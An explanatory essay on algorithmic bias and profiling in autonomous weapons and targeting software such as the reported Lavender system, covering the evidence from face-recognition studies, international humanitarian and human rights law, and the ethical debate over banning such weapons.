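# Algorithmic bias and profiling in autonomous weapons: the legal and ethical dispute

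## What do bias and profiling mean in a targeting system, and what is the evidence for them?

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Since 2017 states have discussed these weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. As of 2024 they had not agreed on a definition, according to a factsheet from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and worked with a broad description similar to the one above. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict and requires the parties to distinguish combatants from civilians.

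Critics of weapons that use sensors and software to select human targets make two complaints. One is that the software will make mistakes more often about some groups than others. The other is that choosing whom to kill from a data profile is wrong in itself, even if the profile is always accurate. Better engineering might resolve the first complaint, but it could not resolve the second.

Algorithmic bias is systematic error in a system's output that falls more heavily on some groups than on others. A classifier that misclassifies 5% of people at random is inaccurate but not biased in this sense. Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for a sample that differs systematically from the population. Chandler (2021), in *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a report for UNIDIR, points out that a model with no statistical bias can still have gender bias, because the population it accurately describes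 is unequal.

Automation bias is a human operator's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Human Rights Watch (2024) notes in its study of Israeli targeting software that people may keep relying on an automated output even when other information contradicts it.

Profiling means inferring from a person's data or appearance that they belong to a category, here that of lawful target. The system works from a target profile, a set of sensor readings or data features that it treats as marking a target. Many target profiles describe objects, such as a tank by its shape or an air-defence radar by its signal, and involve no profiling of people. The system can still be biased, for example if it mistakes one region's farm lorries for army trucks and so puts that region's farmers at greater risk.

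### From training data to attack

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems by its source. Pre-existing bias comes from society and its institutions, technical bias from the limits of hardware and software, and emergent bias from using a system in a setting its designers did not have in mind. A target profile can have all three kinds by the time it is used in an attack.

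Bias starts with the labels, because someone has to decide which past cases count as combatants before a machine can learn to recognise one. Chandler considers what would happen if developers used records from the war in Afghanistan, where gender and age helped decide whom forces treated as an acceptable target. A model trained on those records would probably mark men of military age as potential targets and women and children as non-combatants. It would turn soldiers' judgements from one war into a general rule and apply it to civilian men. Removing sex and age from the inputs would not solve the problem, because dress, uniforms or the carrying of weapons can act as proxies for them.

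The data may also leave people out. Nand Mulchandani, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in 2020 that the data behind current systems did not represent the world's terrain or its faces. Chandler cites a civilian parallel, ImageNet, a database of some 14 million pictures that underlies much of modern computer vision. More than half of its images came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and less than 3% from China and India combined.

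The sensor can also introduce technical bias before any algorithm runs. A camera that underexposes dark skin gives the software worse images of dark-skinned people than of others. A system that tracks phones has a different weakness, because it detects the handset and can only infer who is holding it.

The classifier then turns the readings into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Suppose ordinary civilians in one district score 20 out of 100 on average, and civilians in another score 35 because daily life there more closely resembles the training examples. If the scores are spread similarly around those averages, a single cut-off at 80 will wrongly flag more people in the second district, even though the model has no data on where anyone lives. Raising the cut-off wrongly flags fewer civilians but misses more real targets. Whoever sets the cut-off decides how many mistakes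 to accept, usually without knowing whom they will affect.

After the threshold, a decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a human who decides on the attack, so a person at least has the chance to catch an error. With an autonomous weapon, nobody checks the target after activation. Emergent bias matters most here, because wars seldom happen where the engineers collected their data. Chandler reports that the accuracy of image recognisers fell from 97% on ImageNet to between 50% and 55% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing objects tipped over, at odd angles and in cluttered rooms. A feedback loop can also form if a force records the people it has killed as combatants and later trains on those records, because the training data then includes the original errors as correct examples.

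Chandler proposes a gender-based review of military AI. Developers would document each data set, test the model against benchmarks broken down by gender, age, race and combinations of these, and use test scenarios distinct from the training data. Independent evaluators, including gender specialists, would verify the results. Chandler also recommends a moratorium or ban on systems that could continue or worsen gender-based harm. In the 2024 UNIDIR factsheet, Shimona Mohan and Dongyoun Cho propose including such reviews in the legal reviews that states already conduct on new weapons.

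Measuring errors group by group is difficult because testers need cases in which they know who was a civilian, and in an irregular war that is often disputed. Tests of facial recognition avoid this problem because the tester knows whose photograph is being used. Chandler concedes that there is no straightforward technical fix, and calls ethical approaches to targeting contradictory in one respect, because the people the system has to represent properly are also the people it may help to kill.

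### The civilian evidence

Most of the numbers in this debate come from civilian software. Chandler wrote in 2021 that evidence of bias in civilian AI was easy to find but that there was less research on military applications, and UNIDIR's factsheet repeated the point in 2024. The factsheet also cites a popular figure from a review of 133 AI systems, in which 44% showed gender bias and 26% showed both gender and racial bias. Chandler, citing the same review, describes it as covering 133 *biased* systems. If that description is right, the percentages show how common each kind of bias was among systems already known to be biased, and can't be used as the share of all AI systems that are biased.

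The most quoted experiment tested commercial software that classifies people as male or female from a photograph. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labelled each by perceived gender and by skin type on a dermatologists' scale. In the spring of 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Overall accuracy was respectable, between 87.9% and 93.7%, but it was much lower for some combinations of gender and skin type.

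| Product | Error, darker-skinned women | Error, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% |

The usual summary, 34.7% against 0.8%, therefore compares IBM's worst error rate with Face++'s rate for lighter-skinned men. The gap within IBM's product was slightly wider. To check whether poor photographs from African parliaments explained the result, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and consistent and the members' skin types varied widely. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

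*Gender Shades* tested gender classification, though people often cite it as a test of whether software can recognise a particular person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) criticised this confusion in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, and measured recognition for NIST, the US standards institute. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications and border crossings. The rate of false positives, where the software mistakes two people for the same person, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. The rate of false negatives, where it fails to match two pictures of one person, usually varied by a factor below 3.

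On the better-quality application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers reversed the result for East Asian faces, which fits the idea that training data matter. False positive rates were also higher for women, children and the elderly. Large gaps were common but not inevitable, and they varied widely between products. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a whole database showed no detectable gap in false positives, and NIST (2019) announced that the most equitable of these also ranked among the most accurate.

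Face recognition has improved a great deal since then. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 review from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the error rate in some evaluations has roughly halved every two years. It also reports that differences between demographic groups remain, and that they may be larger in surveillance pictures than benchmarks suggest. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose table was last updated in March 2025, explains that good cameras do not solve the problem, because an algorithm may give one group's faces higher similarity scores across the board and so produce false matches even with pristine portraits. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that demographic disparities were shrinking among the newest entries for age-estimation software in May 2026, but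 estimating an age is a different task from recognising a face.

How far these findings apply to weapons depends on the sensor and the target profile. The face studies are nearly irrelevant to a munition that homes on radar emissions or detects the outline of an armoured vehicle. A thermal camera records heat, so findings about skin tone in ordinary photographs have no obvious counterpart there, although body size and clothing still differ between groups. The NIST results apply most directly to a drone that searches for named individuals on a watch list. NIST warns that when a program searches a list by comparing faces one pair at a time, the gaps in error rates grow if both the list and the passers-by come from an affected group. That would be the usual situation in a war against an armed group drawn from the local population, and the images would be far worse than passport photographs.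 *Gender Shades* becomes relevant if a target profile excludes women, because software that misclassified a woman as a man would remove her protection.

The kind of error matters as well as how often it occurs. A driverless car that fails to detect a pedestrian endangers her. With the same failure, a weapon that fires when it detects a person would not fire at her, but a weapon that holds fire when it detects civilians nearby would put her in danger. Error rates from civilian systems therefore cannot be applied to weapons without considering how the weapon responds to each kind of error.

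There is little public information about fielded weapons. Chandler discusses the Kargu-2, a small attack drone that may have pursued retreating fighters in Libya in March 2020. It was unclear whether an operator was controlling it, and no information was available about its machine-learning model. A promotional video showed it exploding in front of a square target, which did not test whether it can tell one person from another.

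### Lavender

The best-documented case of profiling people for attack involves a decision-support system. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and worked with AI to generate targets. They described a program called Lavender that learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched for them among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost every person a rating from 1 to 100. They said that at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

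The features behind the ratings are less certain. +972 Magazine gives the examples of being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. It takes them from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book describes a "target machine" but does not name Lavender. Human Rights Watch cites a 2023 presentation by an officer of the same unit about a tool that it believes to be Lavender or something closely related. The tool used "positive unlabeled learning", in which a model is trained on confirmed examples of what it is meant to find and many unlabelled cases, but no confirmed examples of the opposite. Its training data would therefore have included known militants but nobody confirmed to be a civilian.

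The officers' accounts describe almost every way that bias can enter a targeting system. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and fed in data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers. The system then sometimes flagged police officers, rescue workers, militants' relatives and men who shared a militant's name and nickname. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that most mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. B. also said that the army lowered the rating at which it attacked on days without enough targets, and that when it defined an operative more broadly, the system began to flag civil defence staff and police.

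On this account, human checking did little. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found it right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking into the reasons. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, mainly to make sure that the voice on the phone was a man's, because the armed wings had no women. That check could remove women marked by mistake but not men, so it concentrated the remaining errors on male civilians, the group that Chandler had warned about three years earlier.

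The Israeli military, the IDF, rejects this account. It told the *Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or estimate who might be one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition.

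Some of this conflict is narrower than it looks. The officers disputed whether human approval of each strike meant anything, not whether it was formally given. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observed that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The claim that no system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which an Israeli officer described software for that purpose, first used in Gaza in 2021. The presentation is evidence that the technology exists, but the figures of 37,000, 10% and 20 seconds still depend on anonymous testimony. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a mid-2024 analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, pointed out that outsiders cannot fully check such claims unless the military opens its systems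 to them.

A second Israeli system, the Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets, whereas Lavender rates people. The military has been much more open about the Gospel than about Lavender. By December 2023 it was saying publicly that the Gospel helped it select many of its targets and reduced civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Human Rights Watch, relying on media reports, lists the family homes of suspected militants among the Gospel's targets, so the difference between the two systems is not absolute. Neither is an autonomous weapon. According to Human Rights Watch, both supply information to planners, and a human separately decides on the attack and carries it out.

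### What an average of 10% can hide

The reported 10% is the share of marked people whom the checkers judged to be wrongly marked. The remaining 90% is the system's precision, the share of people marked as targets who really are targets. That figure is too high if the checkers defined "operative" as loosely as the trainers had, because they would then have counted some rescue workers and police officers as correctly marked. It also applies only to the threshold in use when they drew the sample, and lowering the threshold would normally reduce precision.

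The reported total of 37,000 people and average of 10%, taken at face value, give 3,700 people. Suppose, as an invented example, that the 37,000 consist of a smaller group of police officers, rescue workers and relatives of militants, whose phone records resemble those of fighters, and a larger group of everyone else.

| | People marked | Share wrong | People wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 29,600 | 5% | 1,480 |
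| Smaller group | 7,400 | 30% | 2,220 |
| Total | 37,000 | 10% | 3,700 |

The smaller group makes up a fifth of the list but accounts for 60% of the mistakes, and its error rate is six times that of the larger group. A random check of 300 names would find, on average, 12 errors among 240 people from the larger group and 18 among 60 from the smaller. Reviewers would probably notice the difference if they sorted the results by group, but if they only added them up, they would report 30 errors in 300, or 90% accuracy.

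Precision also differs from the false positive rate, which is the number of people wrongly marked as targets divided by the number of people who are not lawful targets. If about 2.25 million of Gaza's residents were not lawful targets, 3,700 mistakes would mean a false positive rate of only 0.16%, even though the same system would be wrong about roughly one in ten people on its list. Now suppose, again hypothetically, that 50,000 of those 2.25 million belong to the smaller group. The false positive rate would be 4.4% in that group and 0.07% in the larger one. A rescue worker or a militant's cousin who had done nothing to lose his protection would then be about 66 times as likely to be marked as a target as a protected person in the larger group.

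## Does international law forbid biased targeting?

No treaty or customary rule of IHL mentions bias. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), starts from that gap. It adds that IHL is not itself neutral, since it requires armed forces to treat combatants and civilians differently. A lawyer who thinks a biased system is unlawful therefore has to argue that it breaks a rule written for another purpose. Most of the candidate rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its main rules on attacks also bind states outside the treaty, because they are also customary law.

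### Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks

Article 51(4) of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective. A weapon is indiscriminate in this sense because its user cannot confine it to lawful targets, not because it discriminates against a group. It would be just as unlawful if its errors fell on everyone equally.

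Few biased systems would be unlawful in themselves under this rule. A drone that mistakes one region's farm lorries for army trucks may still recognise a warship at sea. Sending it over farms in that region could be unlawful, even though the weapon itself is lawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons in general, arguing that distinction limits where, when and how commanders may use them but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future systems.

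It is not always easy to separate the lawfulness of a weapon from the lawfulness of its use. In 2007 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić over rocket attacks on Zagreb. The judges called the Orkan rocket an indiscriminate weapon, partly because his forces had fired it from the limit of its range. A court could reason similarly about software built only to find fighters without uniforms in a city, if tests showed that it could not distinguish them from the civilian men around them. A moderate gap in error rates between two groups would not be enough to make the software an indiscriminate weapon.

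### Doubt about a person's status

An attacker using a lawful weapon must still decide whether each target is lawful. Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but the article does not specify how much doubt is needed. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule applies only where substantial doubt remains. The United States, which never ratified the Protocol, changed its law of war manual in 2023 to require commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

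Bias affects how much doubt there should be. In the invented example above, the system was wrong about 10% of the people on its list overall but 30% of those in the smaller group, which included rescue workers. An officer who knows this should start from the 30% error rate when reviewing a rescue worker's file. If that leaves doubt, as it almost certainly would, the rescue worker is legally a civilian until better information arrives, even if nobody has proved discrimination.

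Distinction protects civilians from attack, but it does not require a force's mistakes to fall evenly across groups. If the system in the same example had been wrong about 30% of the people in both groups, the inequality would have disappeared, but the legal problem would have been worse.

Experts disagree about how specific a target profile must be. SIPRI gives the example of a profile that treats prepaid phone cards as one sign of a fighter, in a place where migrant workers also use them. Another profile might flag groups of men with rifles, who could be hunting or celebrating. Some of the experts Bruun and Bo consulted thought such general profiles conflict with the duty to assess each person in context. Others replied that IHL leaves armed forces broad discretion over the signs they use. The report's own view is that this discretion does not cover criteria that are unreasonable and lead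 to foreseeable, systematic errors.

Combatants who surrender are also protected. The experts' workshop considered a hypothetical munition that circles over an area searching for people to attack, but holds fire if it detects raised arms. People surrender in other ways too, and training data contain few examples because surrender is rare. The participants broadly agreed that nobody could lawfully use an autonomous weapon against people if it failed to recognise the local ways of surrendering.

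Disability raises a similar problem. Alexander Breitegger, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), has described a deaf person who does not respond to a shouted order and a blind person whose unfolding cane looks like a weapon. A sensor may also mistake the heat from a powered wheelchair for that of a military vehicle. In *The risks of autonomous weapons*, Díaz Figueroa, Henao Orozco and colleagues (2022) argue that such errors would add to existing harms: military and police operations that injure disabled people disproportionately, weak access to justice afterwards, and little say in the UN talks. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots helped fund the article. The article's examples of biased software mostly concern race and gender, because researchers on AI bias have largely left out disability. Its claim about disabled people and weapons is therefore an inference,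 though Breitegger's cases make it plausible.

### May a commander use a system known to be biased?

Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. "Feasible" means practicable given the circumstances, including military considerations. A breach does not require intent. According to SIPRI, a negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be enough, and whether a mistake caused by bias breaks the law depends largely on whether someone could reasonably have foreseen it.

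If a test report shows that software wrongly flags men from one valley six times as often as other men, a commander who has read it can foresee more such mistakes. No rule requires the force to stop using the system, but it must take feasible precautions against the known weakness. It could demand a second source of intelligence for anyone from the valley, raise the threshold for flagging someone, or use the system only against vehicles. With decision-support software, the force can take these precautions at any time before the strike, but with an autonomous weapon the commander must build them in before activation or keep the weapon out of the valley.

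A commander might answer that human analysts would do worse. Tired soldiers also misidentify people, and if analysts wrongly flagged men from the valley even more often than the system did, switching to them would not be much of a precaution. Nelly Kamunde, a Kenyan lawyer who teaches IHL, points out that machines do not get tired and that investigators can audit them. This is a good reason to compare a system with the process it would replace. But whichever makes fewer errors, Article 50(1) still protects a person whose status remains in doubt after both the machine and the analysts have assessed them.

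The need for speed is a weaker excuse. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force which deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot then use lack of time as a defence. That seems right for planned strikes on people in their homes, where the force sets its own pace, but it is less clear for a crew under missile attack. The organisation also holds that a force cannot comply with the law if it fields a system whose behaviour it does not sufficiently understand. That depends largely on what "understanding" means, since commanders lawfully use many devices whose workings they could not explain, provided they have good evidence of how those devices perform in the relevant conditions.

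Bias can also cause software to miss civilians near a target. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If software estimates the number of civilians nearby from phone activity, it will miss people without phones, and the commander will underestimate the expected harm. Old data cause the same error. SIPRI cites an estimate that the share of people with disabilities rises from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% in a conflict, so a pre-war model may undercount those least able to leave. Bruun and Bo regard excluding whole groups from the data as a failure of precaution in itself. In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, a shorter article for the ICRC's blog, Bruun and Bo (2025) conclude that work to reduce bias may be a legal duty as well as good practice.

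### Does the ban on discrimination cover attacks?

The rules discussed so far deal with bias only because it causes errors. One rule, the ban on "adverse distinction" (the IHL term for discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or religion), deals with inequality directly, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies to attacks.

The treaties mostly apply the ban on discrimination to people whom a party to the conflict holds or controls. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions requires humane treatment without adverse distinction for people taking no active part in hostilities. Article 75 of Additional Protocol I covers people "in the power of" a party, such as detainees. A man filmed by a drone from several kilometres away is not obviously in anyone's power. The part of the Protocol on methods and means of warfare contains no ban on discrimination.

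The case for a wider reading rests on rule 88 of the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, which prohibits adverse distinction "in the application of" IHL. Since IHL includes the rules on distinction and precautions, a force that checks targets carefully in one ethnic group's towns and carelessly in another's would, on this reading, be discriminating in how it applies those rules. SIPRI treats the question as open, noting that some states and experts take this view but most states have not addressed it.

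In *Equality and Non-Discrimination in Armed Conflict*, a discussion of his book on the subject, Dvaladze (2024) argues for the wider reading, under which discrimination can result from hostilities as well as from detention, and nobody has to intend it. In the book, he applies this to the practice of treating every man of military age in a suspect area as a target, and concludes that decisions based on such prejudice violate distinction, precautions and the ban on adverse distinction together. Kamunde, who took part in the discussion, describes the discrimination as a further violation, in addition to the unlawful attack. Breitegger is more cautious. He says the rule's application to hostilities is still being examined, and warns that a violation would be hard to prove because a court would need to compare similar attacks in similar circumstances, including the military advantage of each.

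Dvaladze borrows a test from human rights law. A distinction is arbitrary if it treats someone less favourably than others in a similar situation, on the basis of an identifiable characteristic, without an objective and reasonable justification. A system that wrongly flagged civilians of one ethnic group six times as often as other civilians could well meet this test, even if its developers never used ethnicity as an input. It is less clear whether the test covers many of the errors that intelligence officers described with Lavender, which affected police officers, rescue workers and militants' relatives. Occupation and kinship are not on the usual list of grounds, although the list ends with "any other similar criteria".

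Software may make Breitegger's problem of proof easier to solve. Two air strikes months apart are difficult to compare, but if the armed force gives a tester access to its model, the tester can run it on data on thousands of civilians from two groups and count the errors for each group.

### Legal review

The natural time for such a test is before a force adopts the system. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances" by the Protocol or any other rule of international law that applies to the state.

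More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol and so have this duty. The United States, Israel and India are not parties. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of national policy, but lawyers disagree about whether customary law obliges every state to do so. Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law at Liverpool John Moores University, discusses both custom and treaty as bases for the duty in *Are Autonomous Weapon Systems the Subject of Article 36* (2017). Each state reviews its own weapons. Article 36 does not require it to publish the results, and no international body checks them.

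Like the other rules, the article does not mention bias. But reviewers can hardly avoid the subject when a system identifies people, because they have to decide whether a force can direct the weapon at lawful targets in the places where it expects to fight. They cannot judge that from an overall accuracy figure measured somewhere else. The duty to review therefore implies a duty to examine disparities between groups, at least where those disparities could make some uses unlawful. SIPRI suggests, much as Mohan and Cho did for gender, that legal reviewers test for bias and check whether the data represent the intended area of use.

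Reviewing a weapon for bias may be difficult in practice. Private companies build many military systems on general-purpose models, and the reviewers may not see the training data or know where a commander will later send the weapon. DCAF's *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems* (2026) reports on a meeting of 36 experts in Geneva that March. The experts favoured including bias in legal reviews, but the report found no evidence yet that the measures needed to comply with IHL are achievable.

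### Is the existing law enough?

In an early defence of the existing rules, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher of the US Naval War College argued in 2013 that autonomous weapons are not unlawful as such, and that the ordinary law of targeting already forbids using them where they cannot distinguish civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* takes a similar view. Chengeta's *Is the Convention on Conventional Weapons the appropriate framework* records that a small number of states, including the United States, Russia and Britain, also consider existing law adequate.

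Chengeta disagrees about what the law should measure. His *Ethical standards as gap-fillers in the legal governance of autonomous weapon systems* (2022) asks whether a "sinister weapon" could pass an Article 36 review if reviewers leave ethics out. He and Gift Manyatera develop the point historically in *Examining the jus ad bellum – jus in bello-human rights law dichotomy* (2026). Twelve European countries negotiated the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and few African states took part in the 1949 conference. Chengeta and Manyatera accept that African customs contain many of the same humanitarian rules, but they object to making IHL the only test because it leaves aside freedom from domination and racial discrimination, which are central to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights.

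SIPRI takes a position between these two. Bruun and Bo find that existing rules already cover much of the harm, but they want states to clarify what the rules require. Most of the experts they consulted would keep AI-enabled autonomous weapons away from populated areas and use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as weapons stores. *Because We Take Our Values to War* goes further, arguing that a weapon should count as compliant only if it can be free of algorithmic bias. Since SIPRI considers bias impossible to remove completely, that standard would nearly ban any system that uses machine learning.

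Ingvild Bode, who studies international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, is more concerned with how weapons are developed and used than with how lawyers classify the finished product. In a 2024 post on the ICRC's blog, she and Ishmael Bhila used Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories to trace bias through the life cycle of military decision-support software. In earlier work, she and Hendrik Huelss argued that the way armed forces develop and use weapons can change what they regard as appropriate before lawmakers debate it. On that view, repeated reliance on a biased system could lower the standard of "reasonable" verification that lawyers later apply to it.

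The defenders of existing law are right that it forbids the worst cases. A force that knowingly attacks people based on a flag that is wrong 30% of the time is already in breach. The gap is in smaller errors. If a system wrongly flags 1% of civilians in one group and 3% in another, and the force verifies every flag properly, the force may comply with distinction and precautions while exposing the second group to more risk. Only a rule against discrimination would address that difference, and it is uncertain whether IHL's rule covers attacks.

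### Human rights law

Human rights law has clear rules against discrimination. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires the states that have joined it to respect the rights in it without distinction of race, sex, religion or other status. It also prohibits arbitrary killing, even in an emergency. Applying the covenant to war is difficult.

In wartime, lawyers largely use IHL to decide whether a killing is arbitrary, as the International Court of Justice advised in 1996. The right to life therefore adds little to the rules on distinction in an ordinary battle. Non-discrimination could add more, because it applies to differences in treatment that the targeting rules might tolerate. But at the CCW meeting of December 2021, according to Chengeta and Manyatera, several states objected to mentioning human rights law in the report because the forum deals with IHL. Article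 36 requires reviewers to consider any other applicable rule of international law, so that objection is a weak reason to leave human rights law out of legal reviews.

States and treaty bodies disagree about whether human rights treaties apply to military operations abroad. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant does not apply outside a state's territory. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, considers a state bound to respect the right to life of anyone whose life its military activities directly and foreseeably affect. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that Russia lacked jurisdiction over people caught in the active phase of its 2008 war with Georgia. In July 2025, however, it found that Russia did have jurisdiction over people affected by its planned attacks across Ukraine.

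The law is much stricter in policing. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, explains that police may use force only if it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. An officer may not shoot someone for belonging to a category, so target profiles have no lawful equivalent in policing. The two organisations doubt that a machine could read tone of voice or facial expression well enough to judge a threat, or that it could calm a frightened person. They add that people may behave differently in front of a machine, which could then mistake their fear for aggression.

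Their report finds that autonomous weapons conflict with six human rights obligations and principles: life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and remedy. On discrimination, it argues that opaque software would keep operators from noticing and correcting biased choices of target. It considers the effects on people of colour, men and women, and people with disabilities. The argument is strongest for policing, where each use of force needs an individual justification. Its application to war is a prediction based largely on civilian technology, and the report says that such weapons would "likely" be discriminatory. Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots and wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people.

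UN human rights bodies have expressed many of the same concerns, but mostly in documents that do not bind states. The Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 says that countries should not develop or operate autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement unless their use conforms to the right to life. The comment is an authoritative interpretation of a binding treaty but is not itself binding. It also allows a state to argue that its weapon conforms.

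Special rapporteurs are independent experts who report to the UN and can only make recommendations. Christof Heyns, who covered extrajudicial executions, called in 2013 for national moratoria on autonomous weapons. According to Díaz Figueroa and colleagues, Gerard Quinn, then rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, questioned in 2021 whether AI-directed weapons could tell an assistive device from a threat. Rangita de Silva de Alwis, a member of the UN committee on discrimination against women, still described compliance with international humanitarian and human rights law as unresolved in a 2026 lecture, *Weaponization of Technology and human centric approaches*.

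In October 2022, the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, asked its Advisory Committee of 18 independent experts to study the human rights implications of new military technology. The committee's studies and the Council's resolutions cannot make a weapon unlawful, but states may cite them when arguing about what the binding treaties mean.

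## Is targeting people by profile unethical even when it is accurate?

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition founded in 2012 and made up of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, calls the central wrong of autonomous weapons "digital dehumanisation". Its paper *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), by Catherine Connolly, uses the term for reducing people to data and then acting on that data in ways that harm them. This definition can cover a refused loan as well as a drone strike, and Connolly accepts that turning information about people into data is not always a problem. She places autonomous weapons at the severe end of this range because they can injure or kill a person who matches the target profile without anyone having decided to attack that person.

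Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from 2025, adds claims about bias. Put together, the campaign's case runs roughly as follows:

1. A weapon that selects people by sensor and software reduces them to data and so denies their dignity.
2. AI systems reproduce the biases of the societies that build them. Developers can mitigate those biases but cannot eliminate them.
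3. The resulting harm falls most heavily on groups that already suffer discrimination.
4. States should therefore ban autonomous weapons that target people.

Even when critics combine the complaints about profiling and bias, only the bias complaint weakens as errors become rarer or more evenly spread. If engineers cut a weapon's mistakes to a few, spread equally across ethnic groups, critics could still object to the civilian deaths, but no longer to discrimination.

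The claim that bias can never be eliminated also goes further than the civilian evidence, since NIST found no detectable gap in false positives for some accurate face-search algorithms. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life* reports that Fan Yang, an international lawyer at Xiamen University, told a Vienna conference in April 2024 that removing bias from autonomous weapons is technically impossible. He is probably right in practice about weapons used in irregular wars, because nobody could show that the bias had been removed.

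### Biased soldiers and biased machines

People also misjudge strangers by their skin colour, dress and sex. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued since the late 2000s that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until a threat is clear, and it does not feel fear or want revenge. Arkin pointed to a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

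His argument also applies to bias, because a model is easier to test for prejudice than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier at a checkpoint. If the tested machine wrongly attacked fewer civilians in every group than soldiers did, rejecting it because of its remaining bias would mean accepting more civilian deaths, including in the group the objectors wanted to protect.

The ICRC (2021) replies that comparing soldiers with robots is wrong, because people use every weapon. It would compare people attacking targets they have chosen with people releasing a weapon against targets they have not specifically chosen. On this view, the commander's prejudices remain, since someone still writes the target profile and picks the area, and the commander knows less about who will be hit. This comparison is better, but it doesn't show which approach does less harm. The ICRC holds that autonomy makes every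 existing difficulty worse, but that is an empirical claim, and its position paper offers no measurements to support it.

A second reply comes from Acheson (2025), writing for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*. Acheson argues that the lack of emotion Arkin welcomes also removes compassion, and that software would never hesitate or challenge an order. The ICRC likewise values the human capacity to hold fire even when shooting would be lawful. But compassion can be biased too. If soldiers find it easier to pity people who resemble them, their mercy saves lives but does not spread the risk of being killed any more fairly.

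A more serious problem for Arkin's argument is that machine errors repeat. Soldiers have different prejudices, and one may stop another from shooting, but drones running the same software will all make the same mistake whenever they encounter the same local style of dress. Even if soldiers and drones mistakenly kill equal numbers of civilians, the drones will keep killing people from the same groups. A force can also launch more weapons when it doesn't need an operator for each strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) warns that swarms unable to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers could leave no survivors, which may breach the rule against denying quarter.

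One advantage of identical errors is that a single update can correct every drone once someone notices the fault, whereas retraining an army takes years.

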